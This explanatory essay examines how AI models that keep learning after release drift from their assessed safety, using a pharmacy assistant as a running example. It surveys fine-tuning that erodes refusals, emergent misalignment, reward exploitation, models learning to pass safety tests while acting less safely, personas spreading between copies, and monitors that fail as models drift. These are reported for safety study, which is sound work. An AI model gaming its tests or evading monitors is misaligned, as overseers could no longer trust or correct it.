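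Researchers are also working on models that would update themselves more directly. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method published on Google Research's blog in October 2026. During a scheduled "sleep" phase, much like the pharmacy's Sunday nights, a model transfers what it learned during use into its long-term weights and then trains on examples it generated. In tests on a series of new languages, the model lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. Google has not said that it uses the method in a product. If Google did use it, outsiders would not see when the model changed, so they would struggle to choose an earlier version to compare it with.

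In a preprint from November 2026, a model edited its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no independent team had repeated the work. Every session started from the original weights, and the researchers measured each gain against the original model, so small losses could not build up across sessions. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model produced this way.

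## How continued learning changes a model's safety behaviour

The arithmetic for the pharmacy's Sunday updates was based on each update lowering the assistant's rate of correct refusals by the same 0.05 points. Real updates may have less regular effects, since a small change in the weights could alter the assistant's behaviour slightly, a great deal or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

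### Why later training can overwrite safety training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages adjust the same weights. When the pharmacy fine-tunes its assistant, it adjusts those weights again to reduce the error on the new conversations. If none of these conversations contains a harmful request, the error doesn't measure whether the assistant would still refuse one.

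Let g be the gradient of the error on the new examples (the direction in which that error rises fastest) and h the gradient of the error on safety examples. A training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, so the safety error changes by about

−η(g · h).

If g and h point in similar directions, safety improves as a by-product. If they conflict, safety gets worse, and nothing in the training stops the decline. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a collision, in which an update overwrites something that old knowledge still depends on. A sharp loss of earlier skills during new training is called catastrophic forgetting.

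The formula holds only for very small steps, and choosing training examples that conflict little with safety isn't enough to keep a model safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Afterwards, more than 52% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. Random sets of 100 did more damage.

Safety training may also be unusually easy to undo. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so the model learns to begin with a refusal. An update that teaches the pharmacy's assistant to start every answer with the facts could weaken that habit even if it contained nothing harmful.

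Another explanation is that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory in which each dataset pulls on the model in proportion to its size. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training and doesn't reward refusals. In the paper's own experiments, the fine-tuning that most damaged safety also left the models' outputs closest to those of the pretrained versions. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the pull caused the damage.

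### Harmless tasks, one after another

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, and later on finance and science, using 5,000 harmless examples for each field. Their safety score is the average of the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score, and a score for freedom from social bias. They compared plain fine-tuning with several protective methods.

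| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad (removes conflicting parts of updates) | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by 8 to 18 points per field. The order of the first three fields hardly mattered, since the final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. The score of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over three fields.

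The exact figures need some caution because they come from a single preprint on fairly small models. Each test makes up a third of the score, so losing every refusal could lower it by at most 33 points. A fall of 66 points means that truthfulness and bias must have worsened sharply too.

Meanwhile the first model became more useful. Its average score on tests of medicine, law and programming rose from 38.2 to 62.7 over the first three fields, and its general knowledge score fell by only 1.3 points. It would have passed a release check that tested only usefulness.

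Bach and colleagues used three newer models and a different sequence of tasks: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After training on each task, they sent the model 520 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the unsafe answers. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 2.1% and 3.2% of such requests. The table gives the averages over the training stages.

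| Method | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for changing the outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Leaving out high-gradient examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The losses varied a lot between stages. For Llama 3.1 with plain fine-tuning, the average was 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. The researchers attribute this variation mostly to differences between the four tasks. The pharmacy's steady 0.05 points per update is therefore a convenient assumption and probably not typical.

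The last row is their own method, which measures how strongly each example would change the weights and keeps the examples near the middle of the range. The examples with the largest gradients would all have passed a filter for harmful content. Their answers were very short, averaging 11.5 tokens, which clashed with the model's tendency to answer at length.

### How much protection helps

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on a single task (school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing code). The table shows how often it then gave unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

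| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Matching the safe model's internal activity (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Replaying safety examples (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples with the safe model's outputs for them. During fine-tuning, it penalises any departure from those outputs, so they serve as a fixed reference for training rather than for an alarm. For mathematics, 250 stored examples were enough alongside 5,000 new ones.

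With DER, the model solved slightly fewer of the mathematics problems, 22.0% instead of 24.8%. In a related test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. At the pharmacy, for example, the model might refuse to tell a worried parent how much paracetamol is dangerous.

However, a result from one task is weak evidence about the effect of fifty updates. When Guo and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data for each field at twice DER's proportion, the safety score still fell by 27 points over three fields. They didn't use stored outputs, and their score measured more than refusals, so the two results don't contradict each other. But neither shows how well replay would work over a long sequence of updates.

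SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' own method, did best in their sequence. It works as follows:

1. Before each field, it finds the directions in the trainable weights that matter most for safety. On average, about eight directions in each layer accounted for 90% of the variation that they measured on safety examples.
2. During fine-tuning, it removes most of each update that points in those directions. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on safety examples, compared with the previous version.
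3. After each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original rate, it trains the model again on safety examples.

The last step is a safeguard triggered by shift from a fixed reference, and it fired three times in 15 rounds. The output penalty uses a moving reference, comparing each version of the model with the one before.

Even so, the safety score fell by about two points per field, with no sign of levelling off by the fifth. If refusal rates fell by as little, a test on 200 requests would miss it, because it can't reliably detect a difference of less than about six points between two versions. After one field, plain fine-tuning had done enough damage for almost any safety test to detect. SafeAnchor did much less damage but still allowed gradual drift, which makes the fixed reference in its last step more important.

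### Smooth training, sudden change

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps on ordinary instructions. It argues that this contradicts a simple model in which safety declines smoothly with training time. If the pharmacy trains on 3,200 conversations in batches of 32, each Sunday update takes 100 steps, so the whole drop could happen within a single update.

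In other experiments, safety declined more steadily. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that models complied with more harmful requests after each additional pass through the training data. When trained on harmful examples, Llama 3.1 went from almost complete safety to almost none within 20 passes. Training on mathematics and code had a milder effect. Several protective methods delayed the decline, but none stopped it.

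Both patterns can come from the same process. Suppose that a refusal depends on a margin m, the strength of the assistant's tendency to refuse minus its tendency to answer, and that it answers a harmful request with probability

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

In this invented example, the margin starts at 10 and falls by 0.5 with every weekly update.

| Week | Margin | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
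| 9 | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| 18 | 1 | 27% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 26 | −3 | 95% |

The margin falls at a constant rate, but the assistant's behaviour barely changes for two months and then worsens sharply over a few weeks. A gate that tests each version on 10,000 harmful requests and compares it with the previous version has about an even chance of raising a flag in week 9. With 200 requests, the gate doesn't reach an even chance in any one week until week 18, when the assistant already answers 27% of them. If the gate instead compares each version with January's on the same 200 requests, it reaches an even chance by week 13.

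The usual gate catches sudden change more easily than slow change, provided that it tests the right behaviour and the whole collapse doesn't happen between two tests. But the early scores give little warning, because a version with a margin of 6 looks almost as safe as one with a margin of 10.

Bach and colleagues describe earlier work that found a similar pattern by adding random changes to the weights of several well-known models. Safety stayed nearly constant within a region that researchers call the safety basin, then collapsed abruptly at its edge, while general abilities declined gradually from the start. Bach and colleagues suggest that many small updates might keep a model inside the basin when one large update would move it out. That is true if the small updates point in different directions, but if they all point towards the edge, the model will eventually reach it.

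### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also acquire new bad behaviour during fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, models that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) then found a sharp transition between normal and misaligned behaviour during such training, with a matching change inside the model.

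Rao and colleagues looked for that transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and tried the reverse order. To measure its behaviour, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers. The misbehaviour spread, and it appeared soon after the risky training began.

The internal signal was less reliable. At each training step, they compared the path of the weights over the previous five steps with the path over the next five, to find sudden changes in direction. They found one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour or recur in later phases. A trigger based on such turns would have missed most of the changes in behaviour.

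Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent fix for the misbehaviour depended largely on answer length. Training on 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misbehaviour, and further risky training didn't bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the effect largely disappeared and the model could misbehave again.

Some sudden jumps in misalignment may come from the way researchers count it. Rao and colleagues classed a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and their average falls steadily from 45 to 25, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 84%, even though the average never jumps. But a cut-off can reflect a real difference for a customer, such as whether a dose is safe to take.

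Rao and colleagues also tried a standard test of harmful requests, which gave no strong signal. The model still treated most of those requests as before, even though it gave harmful answers to harmless questions. If the pharmacy's gate tested only refusals, it could pass a model like this. *SafeTune* (2026) likewise calls a single safety benchmark an unreliable summary of a model's safety.

### Distance in weights and distance in conduct

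These results show that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. Alssum and colleagues used 5,000 examples and the same training settings for mathematics and for film reviews, yet the model gave unsafe answers ten times as often after training on mathematics. When Bach and colleagues capped the size of each training step, the rate of unsafe answers on Qwen2.5 fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

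The two penalties in Alssum and colleagues' study point the same way. EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value in the safe model, Fᵢ estimates its importance for safety, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a weighted distance in weights, and after mathematics it still allowed unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. DER penalises changes in the model's outputs on harmful requests and allowed 0.5%. But the output penalty in Bach and colleagues' study hardly helped, so it probably matters which requests the penalty covers.

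The direction of a change in a model's weights can matter more for safety than its size. In the set-up of Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning adjusts 131,072 numbers for each weight matrix. If eight directions in that space determined safety, a random change would have on average only 1/128 of its length in those directions, since √(131,072/8) = 128. A change of the same length entirely within them would affect safety 128 times as strongly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) therefore tracks how far training has moved the weights towards known "danger directions".

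These directions may not separate safety from ability cleanly. *SafeTune* cites evidence that no simple division exists. If so, protecting one will always restrict the other to some extent. Distance is still informative, because longer training on the same task usually did more harm.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers alone can guarantee how the model will behave after a further update, even a harmless one. A passing score for one version therefore doesn't show that the next version would also pass.

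### Three ways that goals might change

A model can stop refusing requests without acquiring a new goal. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways a model's goals could also change after release.

**Learning from uncurated work.** Before release, developers can choose training tasks and remove those that reward bad conduct. A model that learns on the job learns to do well at whatever tasks its users give it. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. Researchers have observed the first part of this process. Training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Cursor's model learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. The claim that such changes would grow into lasting goals still rests on argument rather than observation. The post expresses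 cautious optimism that better training of a model's character would resist them, and suggests a small amount of this training before each daily release.

An agent may come to treat its many values as special cases of one simpler value, as some people move from everyday morality to maximising total welfare. The post predicts that this will happen when an agent reflects on its goals, for example because honesty and helpfulness conflict in a task, or because nobody has said what people would want in a new situation. An agent with lasting memory would keep the conclusion after the conversation ended.

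This pathway rests on argument, and the post notes that several researchers disagree. One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post says that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so the habit might extend to larger ones, though this last step is less obvious. Simplification can also be an improvement, as when people extend their moral concern to animals.

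If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's conclusions can reach all the others. This direct spread is a prediction. So far, people have observed only indirect spread, in which some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the persona in other conversations. The argument for direct spread is partly about selection. Unlike other copies, one that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, so the values most likely to spread are also among the more dangerous ones.

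A shared memory would also weaken some triggers. If the pharmacy looked for odd behaviour by comparing copies of its assistant with one another, it would miss a change that reached all of them together. To detect that change, it would need to compare them with a copy that had never read the shared memory.

According to the post, all three pathways are more dangerous when updates are hard to read and can take the model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Plain-text notes are easier to inspect and delete, but also easier for an agent to copy.

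### Drift without any change in the weights

Agents can drift from their goals even when their weights stay fixed, because everything they have read and written in a session affects what they do next. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, tests whether long sessions cause this drift. When the experimenters replaced the agents' earlier work with one long message that repeated a single token, the agents drifted little. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agents' replies with repeated random sentences, the agents drifted more. The study concludes that agents drift mainly because they continue patterns in the earlier text. Stating the goal forcefully nearly eliminated drift in one setting, but it wasn't enough when the agents had to switch goals.

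Newer models resist direct pressure better but can inherit drift from another agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents trade shares for an invented hedge fund, with the goal of maximising its profits. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure. But when the experimenters gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behaviour. A business that upgrades its model but keeps the old agent's history could recreate this situation.

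Such drift doesn't have to grow forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departure from their goals levelled off over many turns of conversation, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it. The paper explains this with a mathematical model in which random disturbances add drift while the influence of earlier turns fades. In the simplest version, the drift levels off as the gap between steadily drifting data and a moving average does. If nine tenths of the drift carries over to the next turn and each turn adds 0.02, the drift settles at 0.2.

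This is good evidence against assuming that every small change adds up, but it depends on the changes fading. Changes to the weights don't fade on their own when a session ends, and if the theory used by Bach and colleagues is right, further training pulls a model away from its safety training. Stored notes can also keep a change from fading. If the pharmacy's assistant writes in its file that customers prefer answers without warnings, every later session starts from that note, and testing only the weights won't find it.

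## Measuring distance from the version that was assessed

The pharmacy tested its assistant in January, and every change since then, whether in the weights or in the stored notes, has made that test a little less relevant. It could measure how far the assistant has moved from the January version and test it again once it has moved too far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) calls such a limit a drift bound. The system may stay in use without a new assessment only while

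D(Mₜ, M₀) ≤ B,

where M₀ is the assessed version, Mₜ is the version in use at time t, D is a measure of distance and B is the bound. M₀ changes only when people complete a new assessment, so it is a fixed reference and small changes add up against it.

The essay gives an example of drift that a bound should catch. A coding assistant refuses some requests, and users object that they work in security, which is often true. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. According to the essay, however, nobody has fully developed drift bounds. Much of the difficulty is in choosing D.

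### Distance in weights

The simplest measure is ‖θₜ − θ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. It requires a saved copy of the January weights and one pass through both sets of weights, but no test questions. It also separates steady drift from random movement. After 52 weekly updates of one unit each, the distance is 52 if the updates all point in the same direction, but only about 7 (√52) if their directions are unrelated.

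But distance in weights poorly predicts changes in behaviour, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. A limit tight enough to exclude the most harmful small change would also stop most useful learning. The measure also leaves out stored notes, and it is undefined if the pharmacy's supplier replaces the model with one of a different size.

### Distance in answers

The pharmacy could instead keep a fixed set of n requests, along with the probabilities that the January version gave to possible answers. The distance is then the average KL divergence between the old and new probabilities:

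D = (1/n) Σ KL(p₀(·|xᵢ) ‖ pₜ(·|xᵢ)).

This takes more computation, because every new version has to process every stored request, but it measures behaviour directly. It also covers the notes if the pharmacy tests the whole assistant and not just the model inside it.

As with the overdose questions, an average can hide a change in a small category. Suppose the assistant should refuse 1% of the stored requests, and its refusal rate on them falls from 95% to 80%. If we count only whether the assistant refuses, the divergence on those requests is about 0.094, which adds less than 0.001 to the overall average. Harmless changes of wording could easily add fifty times as much, so the pharmacy would need a separate bound for requests the assistant should refuse.

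Bounding each update against the previous version gives much less protection than it appears to. When a normal distribution shifts, its divergence from the original grows with the square of the shift. Fifty-two equal steps in one direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001, therefore produce a total divergence of 52² × 0.0001, or about 0.27.

A fixed test set also covers only what somebody thought to include. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality, a change that a pharmacy's test set would be unlikely to cover.

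### Distance along a trait

A third option is to look inside the model for a direction linked to a particular trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find such directions as follows:

1. A language model writes instructions that encourage a trait, such as sycophancy, and others that discourage it, together with questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and another model checks which answers show the trait.
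3. The researchers average the activations over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The difference is the persona vector. If v is that vector scaled to length one, and h₀ and hₜ are the average activations of the old and new versions on the same prompts, then the drift along the trait is

v · (hₜ − h₀).

Finding the vector takes many generated answers, but measuring drift afterwards takes little computation. The researchers used the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a range of datasets and measured malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Drift along each vector correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much of the trait the fine-tuned models showed.

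That is better evidence than anyone has for distance in weights. But the experiments compare models before and after one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the vectors work after fifty. Someone also has to name a trait before it can be measured.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that internal measures will give earlier warning than tests of behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 internal features carry out refusals, they could check those after every batch of updates instead of sampling from an enormous number of possible prompts. The features might also decay before the behaviour changes. In the earlier example of a steadily falling refusal margin, a monitor that measured the margin would have shown the fall from the first week, long before the answers changed much. According to the essay, the tools for this don't exist yet, since current methods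 for studying a model's internals assume that the model doesn't change.

### Monitors that age

If training slowly changes how the model represents sycophancy, a persona vector computed from January's activations will no longer point in the right direction. A monitor that still uses it detects only a fraction cos φ of the drift, where φ is the angle between the old and current directions. Suppose each weekly update turns the direction by one degree. If the turns are unrelated, they add up to about 7 degrees after a year, and the monitor misses less than 1% of the drift. If they all go the same way, they add up to 52 degrees, and the monitor misses 38%.

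Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how changes of this kind affect a classifier. They converted 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings using one of two Qwen models, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the toxic ones. They then added artificial drift to the test embeddings without changing the classifier. Before the drift, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

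Their drift size σ is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each number in the embedding. The angles in the table follow from σ and the length of the smaller embeddings, which have 896 numbers each.

| Drift size σ | Typical change of direction | Classifier's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Up to 17° | AUC falls by less than 5% |
| Above 0.02 | More than 31° | Close to guessing |
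| 0.028 | 40° | AUC of 0.50 |

A drift of 0.02 is a large change because the noise affects all 896 numbers in the embedding. The noise has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, against an embedding of length 1. The paper's abstract understates this by describing the drift as a turn of about one degree, which makes it seem that tiny updates can break a classifier.

Other parts of the result are hard to explain. The paper estimates that at σ = 0.02 the squared signal is 2.79 times the variance of the noise. A typical decision would then flip about 5% of the time, not half the time. The researchers also report a similar collapse after adding the same small vector to every embedding. That should shift all the scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount and hardly affect their ranking, which is all that AUC measures.

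More importantly, all the drift was simulated. Sahoo and colleagues never compared embeddings from two successive versions of a real model, and they list the size of real drift as an unknown. The experiment shows that a monitor can fail abruptly as its inputs drift, but not that ordinary updates bring it close to failing.

After the collapse, the classifier's average confidence was 0.73, compared with 0.85 before, and it made 72% of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that standard monitoring would miss the failure. A person glancing at the average might well miss it, but a trigger that compared the average with a fixed reference would detect the drop, since on 1,000 comments a fall of 0.12 is at least ten standard errors. The trigger would show that something had changed, though not that the classifier had become useless.

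They advise retraining the classifier with every model update and keeping labelled examples for checking it. This is sensible however large the drift really is. The pharmacy could keep the same labelled examples all year, so that each retrained monitor is judged by the same standard.

### Testing paths as well as versions

A drift bound shows where a system is but not where it is heading. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's trajectory, meaning how its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) change as it learns. They argue that full tests after every change are infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

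Before release, evaluators would put the system in a learning sandbox, where it would go through many long series of interactions in parallel. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would switch off its learning and test it. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops them.

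Evaluators could then use these paths to train a forecasting monitor, which predicts the system's later behaviour from its present state and the inputs it is about to receive. A good monitor would also report the uncertainty of its predictions and flag paths that are becoming hard to predict. At the pharmacy, it might warn in March that another two months of the same conversations would probably bring refusals below 90%. A threshold on this forecast could trigger before the damage occurs, which a threshold on the present state cannot do. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to an existing model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a conversation, but forecasts over months of weight updates are still only a proposal.

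Some of the tools for measuring this distance exist. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a testbed that compresses month-long scenarios into hours while keeping the order and timing of events. It accepts agents without modification and carries their memory from one session to the next. For self-driving cars, *ContinualDrive* (2026) scores a sequence of updates to a driving planner against the version before the first update. It also counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage, so improvements elsewhere can't hide a loss. It repeats the training with different random seeds to separate the effect of update order from chance. The paper compares it with three other driving benchmarks, none of which does any of this.

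The interval between tests matters too. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that networks can forget a good deal when they start a new task and then recover. Earlier studies had missed these dips because they tested only at the end of each task. Similarly, an assistant that learns while in use and is tested weekly could become unsafe after one test and recover before the next.

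Even a large sandbox test can miss bad paths. If 300 simulated paths all end well, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. Among a million separately adapted copies, a 1% share would mean 10,000 bad ones. This calculation assumes that simulated users behave like real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two more obstacles, both from the mathematics of dynamical systems. One is sensitivity to small differences. Weather forecasts for weeks ahead fail because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, and a system that learns may behave similarly. Suppose two copies of the pharmacy's assistant differ by 0.001 on a scale where a difference of 1 would matter to customers. If the gap grows by 20% a week, it reaches 1 after 38 weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 13 weeks.

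The other obstacle is that a system may have several possible end states, called attractors. One copy of the assistant might note that customers like short answers, give shorter ones, get good ratings and write more notes favouring short answers. Another might settle into long answers full of warnings. If every sandbox run ends in the second state, the evaluators learn nothing about the first. An attacker can look for inputs that lead to the untested state, and any bad behaviour there may persist after the attack stops.

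In both cases a single path can prove that the problem exists, but no number of good paths can rule it out. The paper reports no experiments of its own on how common these problems are. Pacchiardi and colleagues call that an empirical question and want evaluators to start with today's systems, which already learn within conversations and through stored notes.

### Bounded updates and rollback

Developers could also build systems whose changes are easier to predict. One design that Pacchiardi and colleagues favour is a contractive update rule, under which differences between copies shrink over time. A simple version pulls the weights back towards the assessed version at every update:

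θₜ₊₁ = θ₀ + c(θₜ − θ₀) + uₜ,

where c is between 0 and 1 and the new learning uₜ has a length of at most δ. The distance from the assessed version can then never exceed δ/(1 − c). With c = 0.9, it stays below 10δ however long the system learns.

However, the system also forgets what it should remember. With c = 0.9, a lesson loses half its effect in about seven updates unless later conversations repeat it. The bound also applies to weights, and weight distance is an imperfect guide to behaviour.

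Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, and circuit-breakers, which pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble. The circuit-breaker is another shift-triggered safeguard, so whether it catches gradual drift again depends on what its monitor compares.

Rollback requires a version saved before the decline began. If the pharmacy keeps only the last four weekly versions and takes half a year to detect a slow decline, all four will have declined. Returning to January's version would undo the decline, but it would also undo June's correction to the maximum dose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, and it proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned. With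 those logs, the pharmacy could repeat the year's training from January's version without the conversations that caused the decline, if it could identify them.

### When the system learns from its tests

If a system learns from all its interactions, frequent tests become part of its training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the system could learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. Test questions often have a recognisable style, such as formal wording or a series of systematic probes. An assistant that gets good ratings for caution in such conversations, and for compliance everywhere else, could become less safe in use while its test results improve. A drift bound based on that test would then show no drift, or even an improvement.

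Switching off learning during tests, as in the sandbox, prevents the system from learning from them directly. The tests can still influence it indirectly, because developers choose between versions based on the results. If chance moves each version's score by 0.2 points, and the pharmacy picks the best of 20 equally good candidates every Sunday, the winner's score will be about 0.4 points too high. Using new questions each time would avoid this but make scores harder to compare over the year. The pharmacy could draw one large pool of questions in January and use a fresh part of it each month to test both the current version and January's.

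### The EU's rules

Laws also determine when somebody has to assess a system again, and they differ in whether small changes add up.

Once its duties for high-risk systems (such as those that screen job applicants) apply, the EU's AI Act (2024) will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to one. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose.

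The definition refers to a single change and has no rule for adding changes together. A provider that judges 52 updates one by one could decide that none of them affects compliance. Other parts of the Act offer some protection, because they require systems to meet standards for accuracy and robustness throughout their life and oblige providers to monitor systems in use. If the screening system's accuracy falls below an appropriate level, it breaks those requirements however small each change was, but this protection depends on the provider noticing the decline.

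Under the Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This exception leaves room for bio-creep if the provider's plan only limits the loss from one version to the next, but not if the plan keeps accuracy within two points of the assessed version.

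Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train. One week's update on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even if the Commission added up every update, the pharmacy would need more than 10,000 years to reach a third.

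The criterion is meant to determine who is responsible, not to detect drift. It would also be a poor measure of drift, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to make a model comply with requests it used to refuse.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to a safeguard against gradual change. Its signatories agree to update their risk report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for instance through further training. For their most capable models on the market, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. These scheduled updates are due however slowly a model changes, although the people who write the report can still overlook gradual drift.

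### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to review significant changes to medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device and, if the FDA approves it, make the planned changes without further review. In its guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

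In the impact assessment, the maker has to compare the device with each change against the device with no changes, and discuss the collective effect of all the changes. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires the maker of a new device to compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before those changes, which keeps them from becoming part of the baseline for the new device.

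Under 2017 FDA guidance, makers should compare a device modified outside a plan with the version the agency most recently cleared, not with the version just before the change. Small changes therefore add up in the comparison until the next clearance, which sets a new reference version. A device can still change gradually over a series of clearances, but people outside the company review it each time.

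However, the plan's value depends on its protocol. The maker writes the impact assessment before the changes exist, so it is a forecast. If the protocol requires testing each update only against the previous version, the maker may never compare the updated device with the original on real data.

### Triggers in developers' frameworks

AI companies have written their own rules for when a model needs a new risk assessment, and some early versions explicitly covered gradual improvement. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

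Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar rule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, compared each new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. It required another assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. If each release increased effective compute by 20%, the eighth would pass the fourfold threshold, but no release would pass it if compared only with the one before. The six-month rule covered improvements that Anthropic couldn't yet measure well. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic (2026) recounts that it once finished its evaluations three days late and then lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work.

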